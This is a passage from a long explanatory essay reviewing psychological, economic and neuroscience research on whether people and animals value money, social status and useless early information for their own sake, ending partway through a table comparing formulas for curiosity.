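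The overlap is well established, but it doesn't favour the drug theory over its rivals. If money has acquired value through learning, or if people understand what it will buy, receiving it should still activate the parts of the brain that respond to good outcomes. Two rewards can also activate the same region through different cells. And erotic pictures are one of Lea and Webley's examples of a drug, so the resemblance between money and these pictures is little evidence of how money compares with a reward that serves its function.

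Studies that interfere with a reward or delay it are more informative. *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism* (2018) reports that naloxone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors, reduced the ventral striatum's response to erotic pictures but had no significant effect on its response to winning money. This is some evidence against the idea that money produces pleasure through the same chemistry as older rewards. But a non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no effect, and participants could enjoy the pictures immediately but could only spend the money later.

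*Differences in Discounting Behavior and Brain Responses for Food and Money Reward* compared how much value food and money lost when people had to wait for them. For the 28 participants, both lost a constant proportion of their value with each extra unit of delay, but food lost value faster. The tool theory can explain why they were more patient when waiting for money, since money keeps indefinitely and is useful at any time.

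*Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants*, a review of imaging research, reports that having enough food reduces people's motivation to get more, while their motivation for money doesn't fall in the same way. This again fits the idea that people want money because it is useful, since someone full of chocolate milk may still want shoes. It may also help explain why people can keep earning for so long, because they get no bodily signal to stop. However, people in the overearning experiments earned too much even when the reward was chocolate.

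### Hunger and reminders of money

In *Hungry for Money*, Briers, Pandelaere and colleagues (2006) tested the more specific idea that the desire for money developed out of the desire for food. Hungry people in their experiments were less likely to give to charity than people who had eaten. People in a room that smelled of food gave away less money in a game. In a third experiment, a stronger desire for money led people to eat more sweets, unless they were dieting.

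Giving less away is an indirect measure of wanting money, since hungry people may just be less generous. The effect of hunger on giving now looks doubtful too. *Acute Hunger Does Not Always Undermine Prosociality* (Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues, 2019) reports four studies with 795 people, in which hunger had at most a very small effect on sharing. These studies didn't repeat the original experiments exactly, but the link between hunger and wanting money needs stronger evidence.

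Research on "money priming" has fared worse. *The Psychological Consequences of Money* (Vohs, Mead and Goode, 2006) reported that subtle reminders of money made people less helpful and keener to work alone. Other researchers later reported that such reminders also changed political attitudes. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated one of those later experiments with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found essentially no effect. Rohrer, Pashler and Harris (2015) repeated four money-priming experiments with larger groups than the originals, and none reproduced the original result. Lodder, Ong and colleagues (2019) combined 246 experiments and found a modest average effect, along with clear signs that positive results had been more likely to be published.

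These failures barely weaken the drug theory, because reminding people of money is not the same as making them want it. The evidence from money illusion, the awkwardness of cash presents and the overlap in brain activity doesn't depend on priming, so it still holds. It gives good reason to think people respond to money as more than a neutral means of exchange. But it fits a learned attachment at least as well as an inherited taste for trading or play.

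## Wanting respect and rank

H. L. Hunt may have wanted to outrank other oil magnates more than he wanted to be rich. But someone may want high rank, like money, only for its benefits. These usually include better treatment, more help and more say in decisions.

According to *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015), people give status (respect, admiration and voluntary deference) to those who seem able and willing to help them with their own goals. Because seeming able is enough, people who overrate their own abilities tend to get more status. Status is also specific to a group, so a man whose chess club admires him may have none at work.

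Power, wealth and belonging often accompany status, but a person can have any of them without it. Power is control over resources or punishments, so people defer to a powerful person because they have to. A manager who got his job from his uncle can dismiss staff who don't respect him. Wealth can be measured in money, whereas status exists only in other people's opinions. In a university research group that Shepard observed in the 1950s, status depended mainly on technical skill and had nothing to do with income. Belonging means being liked and accepted, and most people love some friends they don't look up to.

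The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White (2001) distinguished two routes to rank. People gain rank through *dominance* when others give way for fear of being hurt, and through *prestige* when others respect them freely, especially others who want to learn from them. A young hunter who can watch the best hunter in camp avoids years of mistakes, and in return he defers to the better hunter and does him favours. Status here means prestige. Anderson and colleagues leave dominance out of their review, and remark that few scholars, if any, think people have a basic need to frighten others.

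### Is it a basic motive?

Anderson and colleagues collect four criteria from earlier theories of motivation. A motive is fundamental if satisfying it has lasting effects on wellbeing and health, if it drives many kinds of behaviour, if it doesn't derive from another motive, and if it appears in all sorts of people. Only the third criterion directly concerns whether people want status for its own sake, so "fundamental" isn't quite the same as "intrinsic".

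There is plenty of evidence that respect and rank are linked to wellbeing. One study followed business students from their courses into jobs and found that their happiness rose or fell with the respect they felt others gave them. In another, Cohen exposed 106 people to a cold virus and quarantined them for five days. People who had placed themselves lower on a ten-rung ladder of standing in their community were more likely to develop an infection.

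The evidence is weakest on causation. Both studies relied on people's own reports of their standing, and an unhappy person may feel less respected than they are. Anderson and colleagues also cite ratings by others. Fournier found that pupils in grades 7 to 11 whose classmates gave them more status were less depressed, even after controlling for how much the classmates liked them. But depression could also make classmates respect a pupil less. Even if status does improve health, that doesn't show that people want it. Many people have to force themselves to exercise, which also improves health.

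It is easier to show that people pursue status. In laboratory games where participants could contribute to a group fund, the generous ones gained respect, and people gave more when others could see their contributions. People also track their own status closely. They overrate themselves on most desirable qualities, but their ratings of their own status agree with their peers' ratings about as well as the peers agree with one another. In one company where all the vice presidents had identical offices with one-pen desk sets, one vice president switched to a two-pen set, and within four days they all had three pens.

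Evidence that people pursue status doesn't show that they want it for its own sake, because people also pursue things for their benefits. In an experiment by Griskevicius and colleagues, participants who had imagined starting a job with good chances of promotion chose environmentally friendly products over more luxurious ones more often than other participants did. The researchers thought that imagining the job had aroused a desire for status, but it may also have aroused a desire for money, since promotion brings a pay rise.

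The best evidence on whether the desire for status derives from another desire is an experiment by Leary, Cottrell and Phillips (2001). They gave people false reports of how many members of their group wanted them as leader and how many wanted them in the group. Both numbers affected self-esteem, and the effect of being wanted as leader remained after the researchers controlled for how accepted people felt. So a liking for status isn't simply a liking for acceptance. However, belonging is the only rival motive that Anderson and colleagues set out to test in their review. People might also value status because it gets them favours, influence and help, and Anderson and colleagues don't rule this out. Some of the health studies control for income and education, but those are only part of what respect can bring.

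In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries (Tay and Diener, 2011), people who felt respected reported greater wellbeing in every region. Respondents said whether they felt treated with respect and proud of something, but someone can be treated with respect without ranking above anybody.

A more serious problem with inferring that the desire is built in is that people everywhere could have learned it. Anderson and colleagues point out that status differences seem to arise in all human groups and that high status brings rewards in them. They expect this alone to produce a widespread desire for status, whatever evolution did. If so, both explanations predict a universal desire, and its universality doesn't favor either one.

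### Paying for applause

An experiment can make status useless by offering nothing but a moment's recognition from people whom the winner need never see again. Huberman, Loch and Önçüler, in *Status as a Valued Resource*, did this with 80 students at the University of Pennsylvania. (The figures here come from a version of the paper written in 1999.)

The students played in groups of four. Each player started with 30 cards and sent as many as they liked to the experimenter, who shuffled the group's cards together and drew one. The player who had sent that card won the first stage and was the only one to go on to the second. The experimenter then took the winner's remaining cards, added blanks to bring the total back to 30, and drew again. If the card wasn't blank, the winner got $20.

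A player who sends x cards, while the other three send S cards between them, therefore has a chance of getting the $20 equal to

x / (x + S) × (30 − x) / 30

Sending more cards raises the first fraction and lowers the second. If all four players cared only about money and expected the same of the others, each would send about 13 cards.

The game had two versions, with the same money at stake in each. In one, nobody learned who had won the first stage. In the other, the experimenters said beforehand that they would announce who had won, and they encouraged the rest of the group to congratulate the winner.

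| Average number of cards sent | No announcement | Announcement and applause |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 16.7 | 19.7 |
| Women | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Everyone | 16.1 | 17.7 |

The prospect of applause led the men to send three more cards on average, but didn't change how many the women sent. Based on the averages and the formula, a man who sent 19.7 cards instead of 16.7, in a group where the others sent 17.7 each, gave up roughly 26 cents of expected winnings. Across everyone, the increase cost about 11 cents each. Huberman and colleagues conclude that people value status in itself and will give up money for it. If they are right, the experiment still doesn't show that these students would have paid very much for it.

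The announcement may also have changed what the students thought the game was about. Asking everybody to congratulate the winner of the first stage implies that winning it is an achievement, and participants might try harder to oblige the experimenter. Even without applause, players sent about three more cards than they should have if they wanted only money. The paper suggests that winning carries a little status by itself, but some players may have miscalculated, and others may simply like to win. Price and Sheremeta (2011) found that people bid in contests even when the prize was worth nothing. Enjoying a private victory isn't a desire for status, because nobody else thinks better of the winner.

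The difference between men and women is hard to interpret because the applause version had only nine winners. Three of the five male winners said the applause was nice, and one of the four female winners was "a bit embarrassed". Women may care less about status, or they may just enjoy classroom applause less.

Huberman, Loch and Önçüler (2004) found that participants in all five national cultures they studied gave up some money for status. How hard participants strove for status varied a great deal between cultures, in line with an index of how far people in each culture accept unequal power. This suggests that upbringing affects the strength of the desire, though five cultures is a small sample for finding a pattern.

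In *Competitive Preferences and Status as an Incentive*, an experiment on effort at work, people received a flat wage however well they performed, so they weren't competing for money. They still worked harder when they learned how their performance compared with others'. Some paid to sabotage other people's output or to inflate their own. Both make the comparison less accurate, so a person who only wanted to find out how good they were would have no reason to do either. At least some of the participants therefore wanted a higher rank, even if they hadn't earned it.

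### Respect, or more respect than others

Everyone in a group could in principle be respected, but they can't all be respected more than the others, even if respect rises generally. In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) tried to find out which of the two people want, using 226 undergraduates at Berkeley.

In groups of five, the students filled in personality questionnaires. Each then saw made-up scores for the other members and rated everyone's status on a scale from 1 to 7. After a short wait, each student learned the rating the group had supposedly given them and the average rating the others had received, each of which was either 4 or 6. Finally, the students answered questions about their mood, self-esteem and satisfaction with life, and the researchers combined the answers into a single measure of wellbeing.

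Students felt better when their own rating was high, and also when other people's ratings were low. Students rated 6 felt better when the others were rated 4 than when the others were also rated 6, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Students in groups where everyone was rated 6 felt no better than those in groups where everyone was rated 4. Anderson and Hildreth conclude that the students cared only about how their status compared with other people's.

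This conclusion is weaker because the experimenters had said they would use the ratings to choose a leader for a later group exercise. A student with a 6 among 4s could expect to be chosen, but a student with a 6 among 6s had no better chance than a student with a 4 among 4s. Anybody who wanted to lead the exercise would therefore have shown the same pattern that Anderson and Hildreth found. The students may also have wanted real respect and used the comparison to judge how much they were getting, since a 6 from people who give everyone a 6 may not be much of a compliment.

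Research by Tyler and Blader (2002) suggested that people care about being respected, but not about being respected more than others. Anderson and Hildreth object that this research mixed up status with other things, such as performance at school. In their second study, they asked people about status directly, using a kind of question that economists developed for income.

### Choosing a smaller income

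The best-known question of this kind comes from the economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway. A person must choose between two worlds in which prices are the same:

- In one, they earn $50,000 a year and other people earn $25,000.
- In the other, they earn $100,000 and other people earn $200,000.

Solnick and Hemenway's 1998 survey asked people to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the $50,000, although someone who cares only about what money buys should take the $100,000.

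A simple formula shows how much a person must care about comparison to make that choice. Suppose that an income of x is worth

x / r^γ

to them, where r is what other people earn and γ (gamma) is the weight they give to comparison. When γ is 0, they care only about their own income. When γ is 1, they care only about the ratio between their income and other people's. Moving from the second world to the first halves the person's own income and divides everyone else's by eight. It therefore multiplies the value of their income by ½ × 8^γ, which is greater than 1 if γ is more than a third. So a person who chooses the smaller income gives comparison a weight of more than a third.

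People's answers don't imply a fixed weight, though. In another survey with the same amounts, only 33 per cent chose the smaller income. When all the figures were four times as large, 48 per cent did, although the break-even weight was still a third. Perhaps people care more about rank once they can afford what they need, which is easier on $200,000 than on $50,000.

Anderson and Hildreth gave 715 people recruited online a choice between two levels of status. One option was a status of 5 in a group where everybody else averaged 6. The other lowered everybody else to 4 but often lowered the person's own status too. When their own status stayed at 5, 75 per cent chose the second option. When it fell to 4.5, 64 per cent did, and when it fell to 3.33, 27 per cent did. Each person answered only one version of the question, so nobody could adjust later answers to match an earlier one. The average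 weight on comparison was 0.52, so people cared about relative and absolute status roughly equally.

That is less competitive than the Berkeley result. Anderson and Hildreth suggest that people in the survey played down their competitiveness to look good. Another possible explanation is that the survey had no leadership position to win. But relative status could have been useful in the imagined groups too. If five friends disagree about where to have lunch, they can't all defer to one another, and the person with the most status gets their way.

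Income questions have a similar weakness. A person who earns less than everyone around them may lose out in competition for the best houses, even if shop prices haven't changed. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* also argues that answers depend on the survey's design and what respondents know, and that in practice people choose higher real incomes. Shigeoka and Yamada (2016), in *Income-comparison Attitudes in the US and the UK*, found that British respondents compared their incomes with other people's more than American respondents did.

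If people compare themselves with others because they want status, they should do so more on things that others can see. The blog post *Mea Culpa* quotes findings by Carlsson and colleagues that people in Sweden cared a good deal about having a higher income and a better car than others, but not about having more leisure or a safer car. A better car is more likely to impress the neighbours than a safer one, so this fits a desire for status. The post also quotes a study by Alpizar and colleagues that found considerable concern with comparison even for insurance, which earns hardly anyone respect. Some people may therefore be using what others have as a guide to how much is enough, rather than trying to outrank them.

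### Income rank and satisfaction with life

Surveys of people's actual lives avoid the artificiality of imaginary worlds. In *Money and Happiness*, Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010) suggested that people judge their income by its rank, meaning the share of a comparison group who earn less than they do. If five colleagues earn £20,000, £22,000, £24,000, £60,000 and £70,000, the middle one earns more than two of the other four, so her rank is 0.5. Doubling her pay to £48,000 would not change her rank. A £3,000 rise for the lowest earner would move him past one colleague and raise his rank from 0 to 0.25. According to the rank theory, he should gain more satisfaction from his rise than she would from hers.

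In British survey data, Boyce and colleagues compared people with others in the same region or of similar age or education. Income rank within these groups predicted life satisfaction, but neither income itself nor the group's average income had any effect once they took rank into account. Wood, Boyce and colleagues (2012) later reported a similar result for mental distress, using data from 30,000 people over 17 years.

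Other researchers agree that comparison matters but differ on how. In *Neighbors as Negatives*, Luttmer (2004) found that people in the United States with the same income were less happy when their neighbours earned more. Clark, Westergård-Nielsen and Kristensen (2009) found that people in small Danish neighbourhoods were more satisfied with their finances when they ranked higher among their neighbours, but also when the neighbourhood as a whole was richer. Rich neighbours may bring better schools and safer streets, so the overall effect of living among them could depend on whether these benefits outweigh the lower rank.

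Unemployment makes most people unhappy, and Clark found that it hurts more when the people around them have work. Anderson and colleagues suggest that being the only unemployed person in a community means a bigger fall in status. Being the only one may also be lonelier, with nobody else at home during the day.

Evidence of this kind can't show that rank makes people happy, because researchers don't assign incomes at random and cheerful people may be more likely to get promoted. Rank could also predict satisfaction quite well even if nobody compared incomes. An extra £10,000 moves a low earner past many people and a very high earner past almost nobody. If extra money does less for people's satisfaction the more they have, rank and satisfaction will rise with income in a similar way. Finally, earning more than the neighbours isn't the same as being respected by them, and they might resent it.

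### Habit, acceptance and the costs of wanting

Outside the laboratory, respect brings mates, help and resources. Students who have learned this over twenty years won't unlearn it during a short card game. So the students who paid for applause may have sought it out of habit, because being admired is usually useful, rather than for its own sake.

In a questionnaire after the game, 42 per cent of the participants in the applause version described a trade-off between recognition from their peers and a better chance at the money. This is some evidence that they thought about their choice, unlike the people in the overearning experiments, who seem to have kept earning without thinking. People also adjust what they spend on their image to the situation. Blacklow, Sibly and Corman (2021) expected people to spend less on improving their social image when they would interact repeatedly, but the participants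 spent more. A fixed habit should have produced the same spending in both cases. But the increase looks like ordinary self-interest, because a good image is presumably more useful among people one will meet again.

A stronger reply would need a much longer experiment, in which participants repeatedly pay for recognition, see that it never leads to anything, and keep paying. Huberman and colleagues gave each participant only one game. So far, the evidence that people want status for its own sake is weaker than the evidence that animals want to explore, because animals keep exploring when it brings them no food.

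Applause is also a sign of being liked, and some psychologists think that people seek status only to feel accepted. The experiment with false reports of leadership counts against this, and so does the way people behave when they want to be liked. Godfrey, Jones and Lord (1986) told participants to make a conversation partner like them, and the participants smiled, nodded, agreed and gave compliments rather than promoting themselves. Peer ratings of competence also correlate much more strongly with status than with liking, so boasting about achievements would be an odd way to seek acceptance.

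A different worry is that keen status-seekers seem to be worse off. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018), in *Where I Am and Where I Want to Be*, surveyed 680 people online about the status they thought they had and the status they wanted. People who thought they had high status had higher self-esteem and less anxiety. People who wanted high status more had slightly lower self-esteem and clearly more anxiety, however much status they thought they had. Some earlier psychologists had taken such findings to suggest that chasing status is a symptom of poor adjustment rather than a basic motive.

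But Mahadevan and colleagues found the same pattern for acceptance as for status, and nearly everyone counts acceptance as a basic need. People who felt accepted tended to have better mental health, while those who longed for acceptance tended to have worse. The survey took place at a single point in time, so anxiety may make people want status, rather than wanting status making them anxious. It also measured the desire for status partly with the statement "Above all, I want to be successful", which someone could agree with while caring little about respect.

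The survey also found that people who thought they already had a lot of status tended to want more, though the correlation was weak, at 0.16. By contrast, people who felt less accepted wanted acceptance slightly more, as one would expect of a need such as hunger. Mahadevan and colleagues suggest that pursuing status makes more sense for people who already have some, because they have more of the resources needed to win. It may equally be that people who want status badly end up getting it.

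## Paying for information that cannot be used

Experimenters can more easily offer people useless information than respect that could never benefit them, because they can deliver information after the last decision, when nobody can act on it. *Non-instrumental information* is information that can't change any decision or payoff of the person or animal that seeks it. People often seem to want it anyway. *Neural circuitry of information seeking* (Bromberg-Martin and Monosov, 2020) gives the example of voters who stay up late to watch election results, although they can no longer affect the outcome and could find out in the morning.

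Voters may have other reasons for staying up, such as the company of friends or the conversation at work the next day. Laboratory experiments can remove most of these reasons.

### The advance-information task

Psychologists devised the standard test in the 1950s for rats and pigeons. A typical version has four steps:

1. The animal chooses between two coloured targets, say red and green.
2. A shape appears. After red, a circle always means that a reward is coming, and a square means that it isn't. After green, the shapes appear at random and mean nothing.
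3. The animal waits for about ten seconds, whatever the shape was.
4. The reward arrives or it doesn't. The chance is 50 per cent for both colours.

An animal that chooses red learns the outcome ten seconds early but has nothing to decide in that time. If a reward is worth 1 and no reward 0, both colours have an expected utility of 0.5, so an animal that cared only about the reward would have no reason to prefer either.

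When the two options give equal amounts of water, even a very slight liking could produce a strong preference. The animal might just like red. Experimenters can check for this by swapping the colours, but a more convincing test is to make the informative option offer less water. Suppose red gives 8 drops when it gives any, and green gives 10. An animal that keeps choosing red gives up a fifth of its water to find out sooner. This version of the sacrifice test also measures the size of the sacrifice.

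### Thirsty monkeys

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) gave a version of this task to two rhesus macaques. The monkeys chose a target by looking at it, and a few seconds later they got either a big or a small drink of water. Within days, one monkey chose the informative target about 80 per cent of the time and the other almost every time.

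A monkey that knows water is coming might enjoy it more, for example by tensing its cheeks and swishing the water around. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore ran a second version in which an informative shape always appeared well before the water, whichever target the monkey had chosen. The monkeys could now prepare equally well either way, and their choice affected only whether they found out immediately or slightly later. They still chose to find out immediately. They also switched colours when the experimenters swapped the colours' meanings, so neither habit nor a favourite colour explains their choices.

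During the first version, the researchers also recorded the activity of 47 cells deep in the monkeys' brains that they took to be dopamine neurons. Such cells typically fire in a burst when an animal's prospects are better than it expected, and fall quiet when they are worse. The recorded cells fired when a shape signaled a big drink. They also fired earlier in the trial, when the informative target appeared, and tended to fall quiet when only the uninformative target was available. The difference between these two responses was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information. In the other monkey, it was larger on days when that monkey chose information more often.

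The monkeys' expectations about water alone can't explain this. Suppose a big drink is worth 1 and a small one 0. The informative target leads equally often to a shape worth 1 and a shape worth 0, so its learned value should be 0.5. The other target leads to a meaningless shape, which is also worth 0.5. Cells that tracked only expected water should have responded to both targets the same way, so something else must have made the informative one more valuable.

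Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka do not settle why the monkeys valued information they could not use. The monkeys may have disliked being uncertain, or good news may have pleased them more than bad news disappointed them. The recordings also can't show whether the value was inherited or learned, because dopamine neurons respond both to water and to shapes a monkey has learned about in training.

These monkeys didn't have to give up anything for the information. In Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin's *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes* (2015), monkeys reliably sacrificed water to learn the result of a gamble early. They played a video gambling game in which coloured columns showed how much water they could win. According to the University of Rochester, where some of the researchers worked, the monkeys accepted winnings up to 25 per cent smaller to learn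 the result at once. They were also more curious when more water was at stake.

The researchers also found that the orbitofrontal cortex represented the value of information separately from the value of water. This counts somewhat against the idea that the monkeys mistook early news for extra water. Bromberg-Martin and Monosov compare them to a diner who is pleased to get both the menu and the meal but can tell them apart.

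Recordings alone can't show that a brain area causes an animal to seek information. Bromberg-Martin and Monosov describe a later experiment in which researchers inactivated parts of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions. Cells there had become active as monkeys waited for information, but their activity had no comparable link with seeking the reward itself. Inactivating these areas made the monkeys worse at shifting their gaze towards informative signals.

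### News of what might have been

In the standard task, the information is always about a reward the monkey may still get. The monkey might therefore like the circle because circles come before water, and have no interest in information itself. Experimenters can avoid this problem by offering information about a reward the monkey can no longer get.

The case for curiosity is stronger if an animal gives up a reward for information it has no use for, and gives up more when there is more to learn. Macaques appear to have done this in an experiment that let them see what they would have won by choosing differently. They gave up some of their drink to find out, and gave up more when the option they had turned down was more uncertain.

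However, information about a missed reward can be useful if the same options appear again. *Neural responses in macaque prefrontal cortex are linked to strategic exploration* describes a task with recurring options, in which macaques used what they saw of the unchosen option to improve their later choices. Even when an experimenter makes each gamble unrelated to the next, a monkey may not realise it.

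Monkeys do not always take an interest in what they missed. In another experiment, people, capuchins and rhesus macaques played a gambling game in which some rewards were visible and others were hidden. Players who took a visible reward could then look at what the gamble would have given them. Only the people looked at a rate that differed from chance, and they looked much more than the capuchins did. Monkeys' curiosity about missed rewards may depend on the task's details or on how much training they have had.

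### What people will pay

Unlike monkeys, people can be told that the information is useless. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which 80 participants were told this.

Each round was a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of winning 20 cents. During an 18-second wait, participants watched five cards turn over one at a time. They could choose between two sets of cards. In the informative set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards meant a loss. In the other set, the colours were unrelated to the result. The experimenters told participants that the result was already fixed and that their choice of cards couldn't affect it.

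The informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, depending on the round. The experimenters deducted this from the participant's winnings and charged nothing after a loss, so nobody could lose money on a round. At the highest price, buying the information reduced a participant's expected winnings from 10 cents to 7.5.

In the first experiment, 40 people chose the informative cards on 44 per cent of rounds and gave up an average of 2.9 per cent of their available winnings. They nearly always chose the information when it was free and bought it less often as the price rose, but some still bought it at 5 cents. If the four prices came up equally often, the free rounds account for at most 25 of the 44 percentage points, so people must have chosen the informative cards on at least a quarter of the rounds that cost money.

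Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain this. People who bought the cards because they hoped to improve their chances should have learned that the cards didn't help, but the rate of buying didn't change significantly over seven blocks of rounds. Participants had only two seconds to make each choice, which left little time to consider whether the information was worth having. In the overearning experiments, a prompt to think was enough to stop people earning more than they wanted. But Bennett's participants can't have been choosing entirely without thought, because they responded to the price.

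The amounts were also small, and people differed a lot in how often they paid. Participants may have been paying for a little entertainment during a dull wait, since cards are more exciting to watch when they mean something. The information would still not be instrumental in the sense used here, because the entertainment would consist of finding out. Bennett and colleagues instead favour the explanation that people pay to escape prolonged uncertainty.

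People will also risk pain to satisfy their curiosity. Hsee and Ruan (2016) left participants waiting in a room with pens that could give an electric shock when clicked. People clicked more pens when they didn't know which ones would shock them than when coloured stickers marked the ones that would. Boredom alone doesn't explain the difference, because people who knew which pens were harmless could have passed the time by clicking those. In an experiment by Lau and colleagues (2020), people accepted gambles that could end in a shock for the chance to learn how a magic trick worked. Knowing how a trick works could be useful, though, since it might impress other people.

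People also want information about bad things. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred to find out early about a shock they couldn't avoid. This is weaker evidence for an intrinsic desire than it looks, because someone who knows a shock is coming can brace for it.

### From pigeons to goldfish

*To know or not to know* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence from other animals. Pigeons and starlings give up the most food for information, preferring the informative option even when it provides only a fifth as much food as the alternative. Rats also prefer the informative option, but not when choosing it means giving up a lot of food.

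*Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking* (Bussell, Badman and colleagues, 2023) shows that mice give up water to find out early what reward is coming. *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, a press release about the study from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, reports that about 20 per cent of cells in the mice's orbitofrontal cortex behaved differently when the mice expected information. As in the monkeys, the researchers could separate this activity from the response to the expected amount of water. The mice also chose information more often when they had to wait longer for the water.

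Pigeons may not be the most curious of these animals, even though they will give up a lot for information. They seem to have little interest in signals that identify only bad outcomes, which suggests that they want good news rather than information in general. Rats, by contrast, prefer the informative option even when no distinct signal indicates that food is coming.

Goldfish showed no preference for early information, although they had learned how the options worked. Since goldfish can learn that a signal predicts food, the researchers concluded that this kind of learning is not enough to make early signals attractive. Animals that do prefer early signals may have inherited something extra. But this result comes from a single species of fish, and goldfish might respond differently to another version of the task.

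### Early news usually pays

Outside a laboratory, an animal that learns early that no food is coming can look elsewhere. Ajuwon and colleagues describe a model by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2015) that uses this fact to explain starlings' behaviour.

Suppose a bird takes one minute to fly to a bush, and any insect there takes another ten minutes to come out. One kind of bush has an insect only 10 per cent of the time, but the bird can see at once whether there is one. The other kind has an insect half the time, but the bird has to wait to find out.

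| Average time to get one insect | Bird can leave early | Bird always has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Early sign, 10% chance of an insect | 20 minutes | 110 minutes |
| No sign, 50% chance of an insect | 22 minutes | 22 minutes |

When the bird can leave early, nine out of ten visits to the first kind of bush take only a minute, so choosing those bushes gets it slightly more food. In a laboratory where the bird has to sit through every wait, the same choice gets it only a fifth as much food. Real pigeons and starlings will accept about that large a loss. On this view, they are following a rule that gets them the most food in the wild but fails in the laboratory, one of the few places where it does, rather than giving up food for useless information.

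The original model couldn't explain why rats stop choosing information when they have to give up a lot for it. Another version of the objection is that the signal helps an animal prepare, for instance by salivating or by moving to the feeder in time. The second monkey experiment tested this. The benefit of preparing seems too small to make up for losing a large share of the food.

Bromberg-Martin and Monosov suggest how a rule of this kind could explain what people do even when they know that the information is useless. A brain can rarely calculate what a particular piece of information will be worth, so it may judge it partly by what similar information has usually been worth, both in the animal's own upbringing and in the history of its species. They call the result a "value illusion", by analogy with optical illusions, many of which may arise because the brain assumes that a scene is typical.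 Optical illusions usually persist after the viewer learns the truth, so useless information might likewise stay attractive to someone who knows it is useless.

Information can also become useful much later. Wang and Hayden (2020), in *Latent learning, cognitive maps, and curiosity*, propose that curiosity exists to drive latent learning, which brings no reward at the time. For example, rats that wander through a maze without food still learn its layout. This plausibly explains why animals explore, but it fits the advance-information task less well. In that task the animal finds out what it has won a few seconds later anyway, so hearing early gives it nothing extra to remember.

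Even if early information is nearly always useful in the wild, animals could still want it for its own sake. Natural selection or a lifetime of learning could have made it attractive in itself, as sweetness is even when it comes from saccharin. Its usefulness in the wild would then explain where an intrinsic desire for information came from.

The objection is more damaging if the animal is still, in effect, pursuing food. In the wild, a starling would already have flown away after a bad signal. If it ignores the wait in the experiment for that reason, it may want only food and have misjudged how to get it. The experiments on birds don't rule this out. This explanation is less convincing for Bennett's participants, who knew that the cards couldn't affect their winnings. It also doesn't fit the two macaques very well. Their preference for information grew during training, although the information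 never brought them more water. Some of that growth must have come from learning what each colour meant, but if the macaques had expected extra water, that expectation should have faded.

However, none of these experiments can fully apply the removal test. The information participants wanted was useless only during the experiment, like the applause that students paid for, so even a learned liking for information would have had little chance to fade.

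Testing very young animals could help separate the two explanations, but Ajuwon and colleagues say almost nothing is known about how the preference develops. They suggest that if the preference serves to build up knowledge for later use, it should be stronger in the young, who have more to learn. They propose testing this on cuttlefish, which live only about two years, so researchers could follow the preference over a whole lifetime.

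## What curiosity responds to: uncertainty, anticipation and learning

A voter who stays up for the election result may want to stop wondering. She may hope her side has won and want to start enjoying it. Or she may have been making her own forecasts and want to get better at them. Researchers have turned each of these motives into a formula, and the formulas give different predictions about which news people will want most.

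### Formulas for curiosity

On the uncertainty account, information is worth as much as the uncertainty it removes. This resembles the "information gap" theory described in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, which says that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If each possible outcome has a probability p, the entropy in bits is

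H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. For a 50/50 gamble this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1, which is 1 bit. For a 90/10 gamble it gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. The result of the second gamble is less informative on average, because anyone could have guessed it nine times out of ten.

Entropy doesn't depend on the stakes, so a coin toss for a penny and a coin toss for a house both have an entropy of 1 bit. Some researchers use variance instead. For a gamble that pays a prize of size m with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p)m², which also peaks at even odds but grows with the prize.

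On the savouring account, people want good news early because they can enjoy looking forward to the reward. This makes information valuable only if being sure of a prize is more than twice as enjoyable as having half a chance of it. Otherwise someone who didn't know would, on average, enjoy the wait just as much. A simple formula with this property squares the probability, so that looking forward to a prize worth m is worth p²m. A person with half a chance then gets 0.25m of enjoyment if she stays ignorant. If she finds out at once, she gets m half the time and nothing the other half, which averages 0.5m. For any probability, finding out is worth

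pm − p²m = p(1 − p)m

This also peaks at even odds, so with a single prize it is hard to distinguish savouring from a dislike of uncertainty. The two accounts differ more clearly over losses. If m is negative, the value of finding out is also negative, and people should most want to stay ignorant when they are most uncertain.

A related idea is that animals like to see any sign that has often come before a reward, which psychologists call a conditioned reinforcer. So the value of looking for such a sign rises with the chance that it is there, and is highest when the reward is certain and the sign adds no information.

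On the progress account, people enjoy getting better at predicting things. The idea has roots in robotics, where researchers used it to design machines that choose for themselves what to explore. If C₁ is the share of correct predictions in an earlier stretch and C₂ the share in a later one, learning progress is

LP = C₂ − C₁

Someone who is always right makes no progress (1 − 1 = 0), and neither does someone guessing coin tosses (0.5 − 0.5 = 0). Someone whose accuracy improves from 0.5 to 0.8 makes progress of 0.3. Trivial and hopeless tasks should therefore both be unattractive. A lottery with known odds is hopeless in this sense, because past draws don't help predict the next one.

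The table shows the value of learning a lottery's result early, according to each account. The columns use different units, so only the patterns of values within them can be compared.

| Chance of the prize (or loss) | Uncertainty removed (bits) | Savouring a prize of 1 | Dreading a loss of 1 | Liking a good sign | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.1 | 0 |
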